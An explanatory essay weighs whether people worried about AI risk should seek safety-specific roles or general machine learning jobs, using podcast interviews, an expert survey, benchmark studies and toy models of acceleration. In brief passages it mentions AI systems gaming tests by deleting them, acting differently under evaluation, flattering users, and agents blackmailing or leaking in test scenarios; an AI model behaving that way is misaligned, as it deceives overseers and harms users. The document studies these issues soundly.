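# How far people worried about AI risk should prioritise safety-specific work over general machine learning

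## What is the choice between safety-specific work and general machine learning?

Machine learning is a way of making software that learns its behaviour from data, whereas older programs followed rules that people wrote. Most recent progress in artificial intelligence comes from it, and most people in the field work on improving models or products. A much smaller number try to keep AI systems from doing severe harm, which some of them think could include human extinction. The two kinds of work require many of the same skills, so someone who has those skills and is worried about such harm can often apply for either. People who have thought hard about the choice disagree about how much it matters.

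Someone who can train and debug machine learning models might face this choice. She takes severe risk from AI seriously, though she may be quite unsure how likely it is. A speech recognition company has offered her a job. She would rather join a team that studies how AI systems could go badly wrong, but those teams are small and none has made her an offer. Some people argue that she needn't worry much about whether her job is labelled "safety", because making systems work well already makes them safe. Others argue that ordinary work mostly makes everything happen sooner, including the dangers, and that someone who cares about the long run should look for problems the market will not solve.

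### The terms

*Safety-specific work* mainly aims to reduce severe harm from AI systems, for example by testing before release whether a model can break into a computer network on its own. A *general machine learning role* is a research or engineering job, in any organisation, whose main purpose is to make a model or product work, for example by cutting the error rate of a transcription service. *Capabilities work* makes AI systems able to do more, whatever its effect on safety. A clear example is finding a way to train a language model to the same standard with half the computing power.

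*Alignment* means getting an AI system to try to do what its developers or users intend. A typical task is to train a coding assistant to fix the fault when a test fails, instead of deleting the test. *Robustness* means behaving as intended on unusual or hostile inputs as well as typical ones. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, uses the term to cover both inputs that an attacker has designed to cause a failure and settings unlike the model's training data. A *specification* is a statement of what a system should do that people can check its behaviour against, such as "this delivery robot never moves faster than walking pace when a person is within two metres". *Interpretability* researchers try to turn the millions or billions of numbers inside a model into something a person can follow, for example by tracing which of them make the model refuse a request.

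Safety-specific work differs from a general role in its purpose, but work counts as capabilities work because of its effect. The categories therefore overlap, and a researcher who sets out to do alignment can end up doing capabilities work as well. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training then pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Most people would call it an alignment technique, but it also made models far more useful. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, says in its review *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) that the technique has arguably sped up the whole field. CSET calls AI safety a "fuzzy catch-all" without clear boundaries.

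The remaining terms describe what a job does for the world and for the person in it. *Differential progress* means advancing safety relative to capabilities, rather than advancing both together. A better test for deceptive behaviour in models would count if it didn't help anyone train stronger models. The *marginal effect* of a worker is what one additional person changes, not what a whole field achieves. If nine people already run a company's safety tests, the marginal effect of a tenth is the extra tests run and the extra faults found. *Replaceability* is how far someone else would have done the same work if you had not. If a bank loses its favourite candidate for a fraud-detection job, it will hire the next one, and most of the fraud detector will still get built.

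*Career capital* is the skills, knowledge, contacts and reputation that make later work more effective. A year spent keeping large training runs from crashing builds a good deal of it. *Value drift* means losing one's original aims through surroundings and habit, without encountering a good argument against them. For example, an engineer might take a product job for two years in order to learn. If in year five they find their old worry about AI risk faintly embarrassing but cannot say what refuted it, they have probably drifted.

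### Five kinds of job

Many people with machine learning skills end up working on products at ordinary firms. These firms need models for specific problems, such as spotting tumours in scans or forecasting electricity demand. They do not train the most capable general models and have no plans to. 80,000 Hours lists such companies among its alternatives to the big AI developers, on the grounds that people can learn the trade there without advancing transformative AI.

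Academic machine learning without a safety aim ranges from proofs about how fast a learning algorithm converges to new methods for recognising objects in video. Its results are usually public, which matters little for most papers but a lot for the rare one that shows how to train large models more cheaply.

Capabilities work at a *frontier AI company*, one that trains the most capable general models, is a separate case. 80,000 Hours named OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic as the leaders in August 2024, with Mistral and xAI as contenders. The technical jobs include scaling up training runs, improving model design and using hardware more efficiently. Sales, fundraising and marketing staff don't do capabilities work themselves, but 80,000 Hours says the main effect of their jobs is also to help the company succeed and speed up its progress.

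Some work serves both safety and commercial goals. Security is the clearest example. An engineer who stops thieves from copying a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, protects the company's property and keeps a possibly dangerous system out of the wrong hands. Much robustness research also serves both goals. A company unconcerned about catastrophe would still pay for a good part of it, because products that fail on unusual inputs lose customers.

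Safety-specific work mainly aims to reduce severe harm, whether or not it is profitable. People do it in government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, in non-profits such as METR and Apollo Research, which develop tests for dangerous capabilities, in universities, and inside frontier AI companies. Knowing where someone works therefore reveals little about which kind of work they do, since one company may do both capabilities work and safety-specific work. The same technique can also serve either. For example, making a model harder to manipulate is product work if the aim is to keep a chatbot from embarrassing a retailer, but safety-specific work if the aim is to stop anyone from getting instructions for a pathogen out of it.

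"General role" thus covers the tumour scans, the convergence proofs and the giant training run, which have very different effects on how soon powerful AI arrives. 80,000 Hours judges that scaling up the underlying models contributes most to acceleration, and that adapting finished models and building applications on them contributes less, though good applications attract investment that pays for the next round of scaling. This judgement dates from 2024, and the review comes with a warning that it may go out of date quickly. An argument about general work therefore needs to specify the job. Whether a hospital's scan-reader does harm is a separate question from whether a team that halves the cost of training the next frontier model does.

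### Two interviews in 2019

Robert Wiblin, then director of research at 80,000 Hours, raised the question most directly, putting it to two researchers on the organisation's podcast within about two months. *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind’s plan to make AI systems robust & reliable* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), the earlier interview, came out on 3 June. Kohli was a principal scientist at DeepMind, where he ran the AI for science programme and led a team working to make machine learning safe and robust. Wiblin asked him about listeners who wanted to do such safety work but could only get other machine learning jobs.

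Kohli replied that machine learning generally and the robustness problem "are not different from each other". He thought every practitioner should ask whether a system is robust and whether it will cope with cases outside its training, so people can work on the problem anywhere in machine learning.

In *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (Wiblin and Harris, 5 August 2019), Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, discussed work that makes the average product better. He thought it has roughly no net effect on the long run, because it helps with the problems people fear but also brings them closer. He said people who mainly care about the long run should be selective about which problems they work on.

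Kohli and Christiano were not debating each other, and some of the contrast between them comes from Wiblin's summary of the Kohli interview. Christiano had skimmed the transcript and was responding largely to that summary. The claim that people "needn't be especially fussy" about whether their work is safety-specific is Wiblin's gloss. Kohli had been encouraging someone who could not get the job they wanted, which is milder than telling someone with both offers that the choice makes no difference. Christiano also thought a general job could be a sensible step for such an applicant. The two disagree about whether safety-specific work is a distinct thing worth seeking out.

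### The survey of 2023

Four years later, 80,000 Hours asked more people a narrower question. For *Anonymous advice*, which Benjamin Hilton wrote up in 2023, it asked 22 people whether those who want to reduce AI risk should take roles that also advance capabilities. It chose the people it thought best informed and knew to hold a range of views. Eleven replied with short statements, which 80,000 Hours published anonymously and in full, with small edits. It then used them in its review of jobs at frontier AI companies.

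The eleven experts disagree widely. Expert 9 calls people who speed up progress for the sake of safety "extremely irresponsible". Expert 10 thinks the effective altruism community, the source of much concern about AI risk, overstates the harm. Expert 8 wants people who worry about AI risk to spread out through machine learning, including into fields that today look like capabilities work. On a rough reading, four of the eleven oppose capabilities roles by default, with exceptions, five would accept them under conditions, and two look mainly at the kind of project.

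Those numbers are not a reliable guide to how common each view is. 80,000 Hours chose people for the variety of their opinions, so the split partly reflects its selection. Half of those it approached are also missing from the results. The sceptics would make up 15 of the 22 people approached, or 68%, if all eleven missing people agreed with them, but only 4 of 22, or 18%, if none did. 80,000 Hours claims only that the answers are probably a fair representation of the *range* of views in the larger group. It already knew something of those views, which gives the claim some support.

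Anonymity lets an employee of an AI company speak freely, but it also keeps the reader from knowing whether a given expert is paid by one. Readers may want to know because, in Expert 1's experience, people at companies that push capabilities tend to come to believe that alignment will be fairly easy, partly because it suits them to think so. The sample also doesn't show what machine learning researchers in general believe, because 80,000 Hours sought people who were informed about this particular dilemma.

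The survey does establish that well-informed people still disagree. It also gives reasons that readers can weigh without knowing whose they are. Two of the answers are directly relevant to how loose the term "general role" is. Expert 6 separates work on the bottlenecks to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do more or less any intellectual task, from everything else that people call capabilities. The main example of bottleneck work is making it cheaper to train large models that understand the world. Expert 6 says that most academic machine learning is not bottleneck work, and neither are projects that apply the technology to a practical problem. Expert 5, perhaps the most pessimistic of the eleven, sees no existing plan for keeping AGI from destroying the world, but still tells readers that they can take an AI job at a company that does not push the edge of capabilities,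 keeps its research closed and does not draw more people into the field.

The interviews and the survey covered slightly different kinds of work. Christiano's "wash" referred to the average product, while the survey asked about roles that advance capabilities, and its respondents were thinking largely of jobs at the leading companies. A person could consistently agree with Christiano about the speech-recognition firm and with Expert 9 about the frontier training run.

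### What has changed since 2019

When Kohli and Christiano gave their interviews, DeepMind's best-known systems played Go, chess and the video game StarCraft II. Kohli could say then that people deployed machine learning in specific domains, where a limited language was enough to state what the machine should do. DeepMind had a separate AGI safety team to think about the problem of communicating with a machine that could tackle any task. An engineer in a general role would often have trained a model for one job and could have said what that job was.

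Today a few companies train general models and a great many others build on them. The products are increasingly *agents*: systems that pursue a goal over many steps, using software tools as they go, with limited supervision. The *2025 AI Agent Index* is a catalogue of thirty prominent ones, and nearly all of them rely on just three families of model: GPT, Claude and Gemini. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* adds that the exceptions are mainly Chinese and that the data run to the last day of 2025, so this is how matters stood going into 2026. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, only Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Chinese developers run their own models. For 25 of the thirty agents the developers disclose no internal safety results, and for 23 there is no information about testing by outsiders. (Some may have run tests and kept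 quiet about them.)

Product work at an ordinary firm can overlap with work at the frontier. An engineer at a mid-sized software company may never train a large model, and may have little effect on how soon the next one arrives. But if her job is to make an agent finish longer tasks with fewer interruptions from its user, she is building on a frontier model, and the result is the sort of system that people worried about AI risk have in mind. The question of whether making a system work also makes it safer then applies to that agent, rather than to something like speech recognition.

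## Does ordinary machine learning work make AI safer?

### Kohli's argument

Kohli's remark that machine learning and robustness are not different problems rests on an argument he made in pieces across the interview that Wiblin and Harris published. Programmers used to write down how a computer should do a task. In machine learning, they state what they want, usually through examples, and training finds a way to do it. Kohli called machine learning a "translation service" because the developer brings a specification and gets back a system that is supposed to meet it. The specification is always partial. A speech recognition team might have a hundred thousand recordings with correct transcripts, but none of a speaker with a heavy cold.

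Anyone who trains a model has to ask whether it has learned what they meant or only memorised the examples. This is the problem of *generalisation*, which Kohli thinks is the fundamental challenge in all of machine learning. He treats robustness as part of it. For example, an image classifier can be very accurate on ordinary photographs but label a school bus an ostrich after a slight change to the pixels, because it has failed to generalise to a picture that any person would call the same. If he is right, everyone who trains models is working on robustness. Kohli said "absolutely" when Wiblin asked whether improving capabilities generally makes systems safer along the way.

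The premises about partial specifications and generalisation are hard to dispute, but "generalise" can mean two things. Engineers usually test whether a model generalises by checking it on examples they held back from training, which mostly resemble the ones they used. Kohli means that the system behaves as its developer intended, which is more demanding. An engineer can spend years on the first kind of generalisation and hardly work on the second. Kohli recognised this. He said that solving a data set doesn't mean you have solved the problem, and that you can only verify what you can specify. He also pointed out that machines already transcribed speech quickly and quite accurately, but that nobody would rely on them at the United Nations if a mistake could start a war. A speech recognition company will probably reduce errors until its customers stop paying for further improvement, and most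 customers will stop well before the system is reliable enough for that use.

Kohli's conclusion is also weaker than it first sounds. He said that every practitioner *should* be thinking about whether their system generalises, but people in general roles may not follow that advice. When Wiblin asked whether it might be better to delay some capabilities research until more safety work was done, Kohli said it depends on the context. His main tip for standing out as a researcher was to find important problems that other people aren't thinking about, which is close to what Christiano told people who care about the long run.

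The history of ordinary software gives his view some support. Windows used to crash often, and Kohli credits two or three decades of work on testing and formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification) with making such crashes rare. But he also said that either "nature" or an adversary will find a bug, and adversaries still find many. Commercial work has been much better at preventing accidental failures than at preventing attacks.

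### The seatbelt and the bridge

Kohli doesn't think safety work holds back progress, though many people do. He compares two people driving around the planet, one with a seatbelt and one without. In his comparison, the seatbelt hardly matters over a kilometre, but the driver wearing it is the one who will complete the trip.

Suppose, for illustration, that a driver without a seat belt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying in a crash on each kilometre. The driver has a 99.999% chance of surviving one kilometre, but only about a 67% chance of surviving 40,000. If a belt halves the risk per kilometre, the chance of surviving 40,000 rises to about 82%. Likewise, a company that plans to run a system billions of times has a selfish reason to remove even rare failures, provided that it suffers from them, as the driver does. It has less reason if most of the harm falls on other people, or if a close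 rival makes it care only about the system's first runs.

Another problem with using the seatbelt comparison to defend general machine learning jobs is that a seatbelt is a separate part that someone has to fit. An engineer who makes the engine more powerful doesn't improve the seatbelt. The comparison is a good argument that companies should want safety work, but it doesn't show that general machine learning work is safety work.

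Bridge building is a better comparison for that purpose. Wiblin raised it, having heard it from someone else, and Kohli agreed. Nobody divides engineers into those who build bridges and those who stop bridges from falling down, because a bridge has to stay up to work. In their introduction to the episode, Wiblin and Harris add that Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the field's most popular textbook, has suggested that people might stop speaking of "AI safety research" if safety is part of ordinary AI design.

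The bridge comparison holds where the dangerous failure is also a failure of the product, as when a tumour detector misses tumours. The comparison fails in two kinds of case. The first is misuse, which good engineering doesn't prevent. A model that answers chemistry questions perfectly will also answer a poisoner's, just as a sound bridge will carry an invading army. The second is harm that testing misses. Inspection doesn't change how a bridge performs, but an AI system might behave differently when it is being tested, or pass every test its customers care about and still do something harmful in a situation that none of them tried.

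### The blurred boundary

Expert 8, an anonymous respondent to the 80,000 Hours survey, defends general work without relying on Kohli's premises, arguing only that people can't separate safety from capabilities well enough for the distinction to guide a career. Expert 8 accepts that the distinction makes sense in the abstract and wants funders and large companies to take it into account. But interpretability, robustness and the alignment of present-day models all plausibly advance both safety and capabilities. Even work that improves only safety can be dangerous if it hides signs of a later problem or encourages someone to deploy a model they would otherwise have held back.

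Expert 8 also says that, several years before the survey, safety researchers mostly treated working out the computations inside a network and aligning existing deep learning models as peripheral topics. By 2023 many of them regarded both as valuable long-term bets. Expert 8 expects the same to happen to subjects that now look like capabilities work, such as security, continuous learning and the interaction between people and AI. Expert 8 therefore recommends that people worried about AI risk build skills across all of them.

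This is a reasonable case for variety, but it rests on little evidence. Expert 8 names two topics that became central and doesn't count those that looked just as promising and led nowhere. Many cases are also clear even if the boundary is blurred. It may be impossible to say whether a robustness project is mainly safety work, but a better way of ranking advertisements is easy to classify as general machine learning. Expert 9 adds that much of the most promising alignment work has implications for capabilities, while the reverse is rarely true, "and only accidentally so". If that is right, someone who picks a capabilities project at random shouldn't expect it to contribute much to safety.

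### How much safety work does academia do by accident?

*The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a post that a PhD student published on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2020, argues that academic machine learning is so big a field that even rare accidental contributions to safety could add up. It notes that people who call AI safety neglected usually count only the dedicated safety community. The post cites a 2019 review that covered about 110 AI researchers, most of them in or near that community, and roughly estimates that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists work on AI.

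The next step is to estimate how much of the academic work is relevant. Let C be the share of academic AI work that goes into capabilities and S the share that goes into the safety of existing systems. Let CS be the fraction of the capabilities work that also helps make existing systems safe. Finally, let SL be the fraction of work on existing systems' safety that will also help with far more advanced ones. Then:

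relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

The post says that none of these values is obvious, and it uses invented ones to show how the formula behaves. With 90,000 academics, C at 90%, S at 2%, CS at 5% and SL at 10%, the relevant share is 0.65%, or the equivalent of 585 people. The post then assumes that this work is 80% less effective per unit than work aimed directly at the problem, which leaves the equivalent of 117 dedicated researchers. On these numbers, academics who hardly think about advanced AI would contribute as much as the whole community of dedicated researchers.

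The result depends heavily on the guesses. If SL is 1%, the 117 become 12. The discount matters just as much, and commenters on the post disagreed widely about it. One wouldn't have been surprised if lacking the right motive made work on a topic 10% less useful, or 98%. Another thought the dedicated community was doing about 70% of the valuable work, and pointed out that the post lists nine academic contributions from about two decades, then two from the dedicated community, both from 2019, that seem more significant. A third said that by the same reasoning animal welfare isn't neglected, since a huge academic field studies animals. The author was highly confident that academia makes a notable contribution but had little confidence in the particular figures, and later summed up the post as "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound".

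One commenter, who was deploying AI models in hospital radiology clinics, was under plenty of commercial pressure to make systems robust. His team had to build extra models to catch unusual scans and to check that the image showed the right body part. But he also thought that over 90% of research on explaining AI decisions had very little value for understanding how models work inside, which suggests that a large and growing literature can share a name with a safety problem and do little to solve it.

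Suppose that the generous version of the estimate is right anyway. It describes the total for a field, and someone choosing a job needs to know what one more person adds. If 90,000 academics do as much as 117 dedicated researchers, it takes about 770 of them to match one. An academic who spends all her time on the relevant part would be worth a fifth of a dedicated researcher, or about 150 times the average. So even on assumptions that make the field's accidental contribution look large, it matters a great deal which topic a person picks. (These are averages, and what an extra person changes also depends on who would otherwise have done the work.)

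Expert 8 uses a similar division to argue that a worried person does little harm in a capabilities job. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more is an increase of 1 in 6,000. But one more typical author also adds only about a six-thousandth of whatever safety the field produces by accident. The case for such jobs therefore needs some benefit beyond the typical work, and Expert 8 mostly cites what worried people would learn and their influence over colleagues.

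### Learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the usual example of a technique that can make models both safer and more useful. In the standard version, developers train a second model to predict which answers human raters prefer, then adjust the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Before this training, the language model mostly continues whatever text it receives. Afterwards it usually tries to do what the user asked, and it can learn to refuse requests that the raters thought it should refuse.

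Aligning a language model is most of what turns it from a research curiosity into something people will pay for. Expert 6 in the 80,000 Hours survey says that aligning language models makes them more useful and so can count as capabilities work. But it doesn't give the underlying model a much better understanding of the world, which people generally see as a key driver of misalignment risk. On this view, aligning language models is worthwhile because it makes them more helpful without making them more dangerous.

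The opposing argument is that a useful product attracts customers and investors, whose money pays for a bigger model that does understand the world better. Expert 6 lists this among the ways capabilities work can bring AGI closer, so both effects can be real. How far the technique sped up the field is a matter of judgement, and whether the extra speed was bad is a separate question.

The example shows an alignment technique making models more useful. People often take it to show that safety and capabilities are the same thing, but Kohli's claim needs evidence of the reverse, that product work makes models safer. Suppose an engineer uses human feedback to improve a shopping assistant. Her raters will mark down answers that are rude or obviously wrong, so the assistant will improve in those respects, but they can't mark down mistakes they don't notice. The tuning can also have side effects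 that no rater asked for. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after developers tuned them for chat, a process that often includes human feedback. After tuning, the error in the models' confidence rose by 11.5% on average, making it a worse guide to whether they were right.

### Do safety scores rise with capability?

That study's main purpose was to test whether benchmarks meant to measure safety measure anything other than general ability. If better models automatically get better safety scores, a company can train a larger model and advertise the result as safety progress. The study's title refers to this practice. The same data also provide a rough test of Kohli's view, because if making systems work well makes them safe, safety scores should rise with capability.

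Ren and colleagues first gave each of 26 chat models a single capabilities score. They collected the models' results on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning, including school mathematics and medical exam questions, and put them on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted mix of results that varied most between models. Each model's value on that mix became its capabilities score. The mix accounted for 70.8% of the variation, so a model that did well on one test tended to do well on the others. Next, they ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, reversing the safety scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of +1 means the rankings are in the same order, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are in reverse order.

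For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 0.40 as low.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts | +0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | +0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | +0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people tend to prefer | +0.79 |
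| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions | +0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to get round its safeguards | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful conduct in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the benchmarks were closely tied to capability. The results on that half support Kohli's view, since more capable models knew more about ethics, repeated fewer misconceptions and gave answers that people liked better. But the models that scored best on moral knowledge also tended to flatter their users more, so knowing what is right did not ensure that they did it. Chat tuning alone can't explain this, because the correlation was almost the same (−0.66) among models without it. The WMDP result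 is close to true by definition, since a model that knows more biology knows more dangerous biology. Making the system work better won't remove that danger, because people can still misuse a system that works well.

The robustness results are most relevant to Kohli, since that was his field. Ren and colleagues tested image models that developers had trained to resist attacks. On a set of natural but difficult photographs, the models' performance correlated almost perfectly with ordinary accuracy (+0.98). Against an attack that alters the pixels very slightly, which can make a model label a school bus as an ostrich, the correlation was −0.42. Language models showed a similar split between older tests with tricky text and modern jailbreaks. Ordinary progress seems to have helped models handle unusual inputs but not hostile ones.

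These results are dated, since the top model in the published list of capability scores was Mixtral 8x22B, and later systems are far more capable. Three studies from 2026 partly replicate the findings but also complicate them.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with scores on capability tests than with one another. For privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlation was strongly negative, so more capable models did worse. The main exceptions were tests of refusing harmful requests and tests of avoiding needless refusals, and models that scored well on one of these tended to score badly on the other. The overall pattern held for models released both before and after October 2024. But tests meant to measure the same kind of safety often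 agreed only weakly, and a test's format was a better predictor than its subject of which other tests it would agree with.

If safety tests don't agree with each other, it makes little sense to ask whether "safety" as a whole rises with capability. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found similar disagreement across eight benchmarks and 134 models. A single underlying trait explained only 47% of the variation, and the final analysis used three. One was how strictly a model refuses requests, which was almost unrelated to the trait measured by TruthfulQA.

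The third study covers agents, which more and more product engineers now build. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) measured the general knowledge of about twenty models released in 2024 and 2025. Knowledge correlated at +0.60 with finishing customer-service tasks, −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional office scenarios, and +0.08 with resisting jailbreaks. When they added more models, the last two figures moved to −0.16 and +0.34, with wide margins of error. They describe the work as exploratory and show how small samples can mislead. An apparent trade-off between two safety tests at seven models (−0.64) vanished at eighteen (+0.02). The data can't settle whether capable agents are safer or more dangerous, but they do show that success at a task is a poor guide to how safe an agent is.

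### Why these correlations don't describe a job

The studies in the table compare finished models, and each model contains the work of everyone who helped to build it, so the table can't show what general machine learning work alone does for safety.

Capability and safety can be correlated even if general engineering does nothing for safety. If three companies have 10, 100 and 1,000 general engineers and 1, 10 and 100 safety staff, and the engineers produce all of the capability and the safety staff all of the safety, the largest company will have the most capable and the safest model, and the correlation will be +1. Some of the positive correlations may have this cause, because real companies that can afford large training runs can also afford more safety staff. Negative correlations can mislead too. If companies apply their strictest safeguards to their strongest models, a low correlation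 may hide a danger that rises with capability but that deliberate safety work has held down.

Some evidence suggests that what a developer does affects a model's safety, apart from how capable the model is. Wang and colleagues found that models with similar knowledge scores differed in safety from one company to another, and that within companies the relation between capability and safety averaged near zero. They don't claim to know the cause, which could be safety staff, training data or company policy.

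A ranking also doesn't show how large the improvement was. Each model can score higher than the last on a safety test even if the best is still far from safe enough or all the scores are nearly the same.

Even where greater capability improves a safety property, that is a weak reason to take a general machine learning job. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to leave such problems alone, because larger models will probably solve them anyway. So the failures that ordinary work fixes best are the ones that least need another person worried about AI risk. Measuring what the speech recognition engineer adds would require comparing the same product with and without her changes, on failures that could do serious harm. None of these four studies makes that comparison.

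## Does speeding up the whole field help, harm or cancel out?

Even if Kohli is right that ordinary machine learning work makes systems somewhat safer, it also makes powerful systems arrive sooner, which leaves less time to prepare for them. Whether a general job does good or harm depends on which effect is larger. Christiano thinks they roughly cancel out for the average job.

### Timing and direction

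In the part of the interview that Bensinger (2019) posted in *Kohli episode discussion in 80K's Christiano interview*, Christiano distinguishes work that mainly changes when things become possible from work that mainly changes the trajectory of development. If one team finds a faster training method six months before another team would have, it changes a date. If someone learns to detect deception in a model before models are capable enough for deception to be disastrous, they change what happens when models become that capable. Christiano sees alignment work as an attempt to change the trajectory.

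He said that by this standard the average contribution of AI work is "almost by definition zero". If everyone in the field, safety researchers included, started working 10% faster, the field would reach every milestone sooner but would have done the same amount of safety work by then. The world would face the same danger earlier and be equally well prepared for it.

Differential technological development means holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up those that make the world safer. The idea is older than the current debate about AI. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, traces the term to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Differential progress applies the same idea within a single field.

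Christiano was talking about averages and didn't think every job has zero net effect. For example, he expected someone who cares about making a product robust to make many small decisions that help. Wiblin asked whether people should be happy if all AI work, on both safety and capabilities, went 20% faster, and noted that there was no consensus. Christiano thought such a speed-up would matter little for alignment, apart from side effects that are hard to reason about, such as how much computing hardware exists when powerful AI arrives. Bensinger, whose views are generally closer to Christiano's than to Kohli's, disagreed and would consider it bad news if AI progress had sped up across the board.

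### A simple model

The simple algebraic model below shows why the average job has zero net effect and what would change that. It is only an illustration. Its numbers are invented, and neither Christiano nor the survey respondents used it.

Suppose a typical person in the field produces one unit of work a year, which can be safety, capability or a mixture. The whole field produces S units of safety and C units of capability a year. Dangerous AI arrives when capability reaches a fixed level. A new job adds s units of safety and c units of capability.

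The field would have needed c/C years to produce the job's capability work, so the danger now arrives c/C years earlier. In that time the field would have done S × c/C units of safety work, which now won't happen before the danger arrives. So:

net effect of the job = s − (c × S/C)

If a field of 6,000 people produces 600 units of safety and 5,400 of capability a year, the average job adds 0.1 units of safety and 0.9 of capability. The extra capability brings the danger forward by 0.9/5,400 of a year, or about an hour and a half. The field would have done 0.1 units of safety work in that time, the same amount the job added, so the net effect is zero.

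The formula gives zero for an average job whatever the numbers, because an average job mixes safety and capability in the same ratio as the whole field (s/c = S/C). Jobs with a different mix don't net to zero. A pure capabilities job (s = 0, c = 1) nets −0.11, and a safety job that also advances capabilities a little (s = 0.9, c = 0.1) nets about +0.89.

On these numbers, the average job and even the pure capabilities job are close to harmless. The main reason against taking either is that the person could have done safety work instead, which would do eight times as much good as pure capabilities work does harm. For someone with no safety offer, only the small harm counts against taking the general job.

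### Progress that needs calendar time

The model so far assumes that all preparation comes from labour, so that twice as many people would prepare the world twice as fast. Some preparation takes years however many people work on it. Legislatures need time to pass laws, and some research can't start until earlier research has finished. Call this progress G units a year. When the danger arrives earlier, the world loses some of G as well as some of S:

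net effect of the job = s − (c × (S + G)/C)

The table compares four jobs in two cases, one with no such progress and one with G at 600, meaning that the passing of time does as much good as all the safety researchers together.

| Job | Safety added (s) | Capability added (c) | Net effect, G = 0 | Net effect, G = 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure capabilities | 0 | 1 | −0.11 | −0.22 |
| Average | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.10 |
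| Product work with extra care for robustness | 0.15 | 0.85 | +0.06 | −0.04 |
| Safety | 0.9 | 0.1 | +0.89 | +0.88 |

The average job now does slight harm, because it makes up for the labour the world loses but not for the lost time. A job would have to be about 18% safety work to break even, compared with the field's average of 10%, while the effect of the safety job hardly changes.

Expert 3, an anonymous respondent to the 80,000 Hours survey, believes this kind of progress matters a great deal. In Expert 3's example, an alignment problem takes 20 years to solve without an AGI to study and 10 years with one, and humanity has 5 years between inventing AGI and someone destroying the world with it. If the work proceeds steadily, people can do half of it in those five years. The other half takes ten years without an AGI, so if AGI is ten years away, they need to start now to finish in time.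 Expert 3 grants that some alignment work will become much easier once AGI exists, but thinks people who wait for it are losing time they can't recover.

Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, made a similar argument in *A note about differential technological development*. He imagines that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that different people work on at the same time, but the other 100 come in four pieces that each take 25 years however many people help. If AGI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years is fatal because the 25-year pieces can't be finished in time, even if all 900 of the other person-years are completed in exchange. Soares therefore rejects a common defence of research that advances both alignment and capabilities, which is that it advances alignment more. He suspects that such research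 mostly produces alignment work that could have been done quickly anyway.

His evidence is the history of mathematics and physics. He thinks fields often develop around slightly wrong concepts, which last until a new generation replaces them. One commenter pointed out that his examples are all theoretical, and that engineering can go much faster with more people, as it does in wartime. Another replied that alignment isn't yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows how to do it even in principle. A third thought rough practical methods of alignment might be enough if people could use each generation of aligned systems to help align the next.

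So G depends partly on whether alignment turns out to be more like general relativity or more like building aircraft, and nobody has measured that. G probably isn't zero, since even people who think alignment is ordinary engineering usually want laws and institutions to be ready in time.

In Soares's example, losing one year does no harm but losing a second is catastrophic, a pattern that a steady rate leaves out. Since nobody knows where such a threshold is, an individual can only run a small risk of pushing the world past it. If it could be anywhere within a 20-year range, the hour and a half that an average job takes away has about a 1 in 120,000 chance of doing so. People who agree on that number may still disagree about whether to care about a tiny probability of an enormous harm.

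### Does one more person matter?

Two of the survey's respondents disagree about how much one person's choice affects how soon advanced AI arrives. Expert 8 thinks that adding one author to a conference of 6,000 matters less than what that person could learn and how they might influence others. Expert 9 says that a talented person who chooses safety over capabilities has double the impact, because they slow capabilities progress as well as speeding up alignment.

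The formula supports part of Expert 8's claim. The whole field loses the hour and a half, so the loss has to be compared with what one person could otherwise do, not judged by how short it sounds. On the invented numbers, a year of pure capabilities work loses 0.11 units, which the same person could make up with about six and a half weeks in the safety job. With G at 600, it would take about three months. The capabilities job could easily be worth it if it makes someone a noticeably better safety researcher later on, and they do go on to become one.

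Expert 8 needs two assumptions to get that result. The new person must add about as much capability as the average author, and each added unit of capability must not reduce the world's preparation by much. Expert 8 partly states the second, saying that shortening timelines today loses little safety compared with what is gained by being better placed near the critical period.

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) objects to this style of reasoning because small accelerations add up if every alignment researcher excuses their own. They do, but the benefits add up too. If 600 worried people took pure capabilities jobs, they would do about 67 units of harm a year, but both the harm and the benefit would be 600 times one person's, so whichever was larger for one person would still be larger for the group. The objection works better against people who argue only that their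 effect is tiny, without asking what they gain in return. 80,000 Hours is also wary of Expert 8's argument, because people could use it to justify unethical actions, but doesn't dismiss it.

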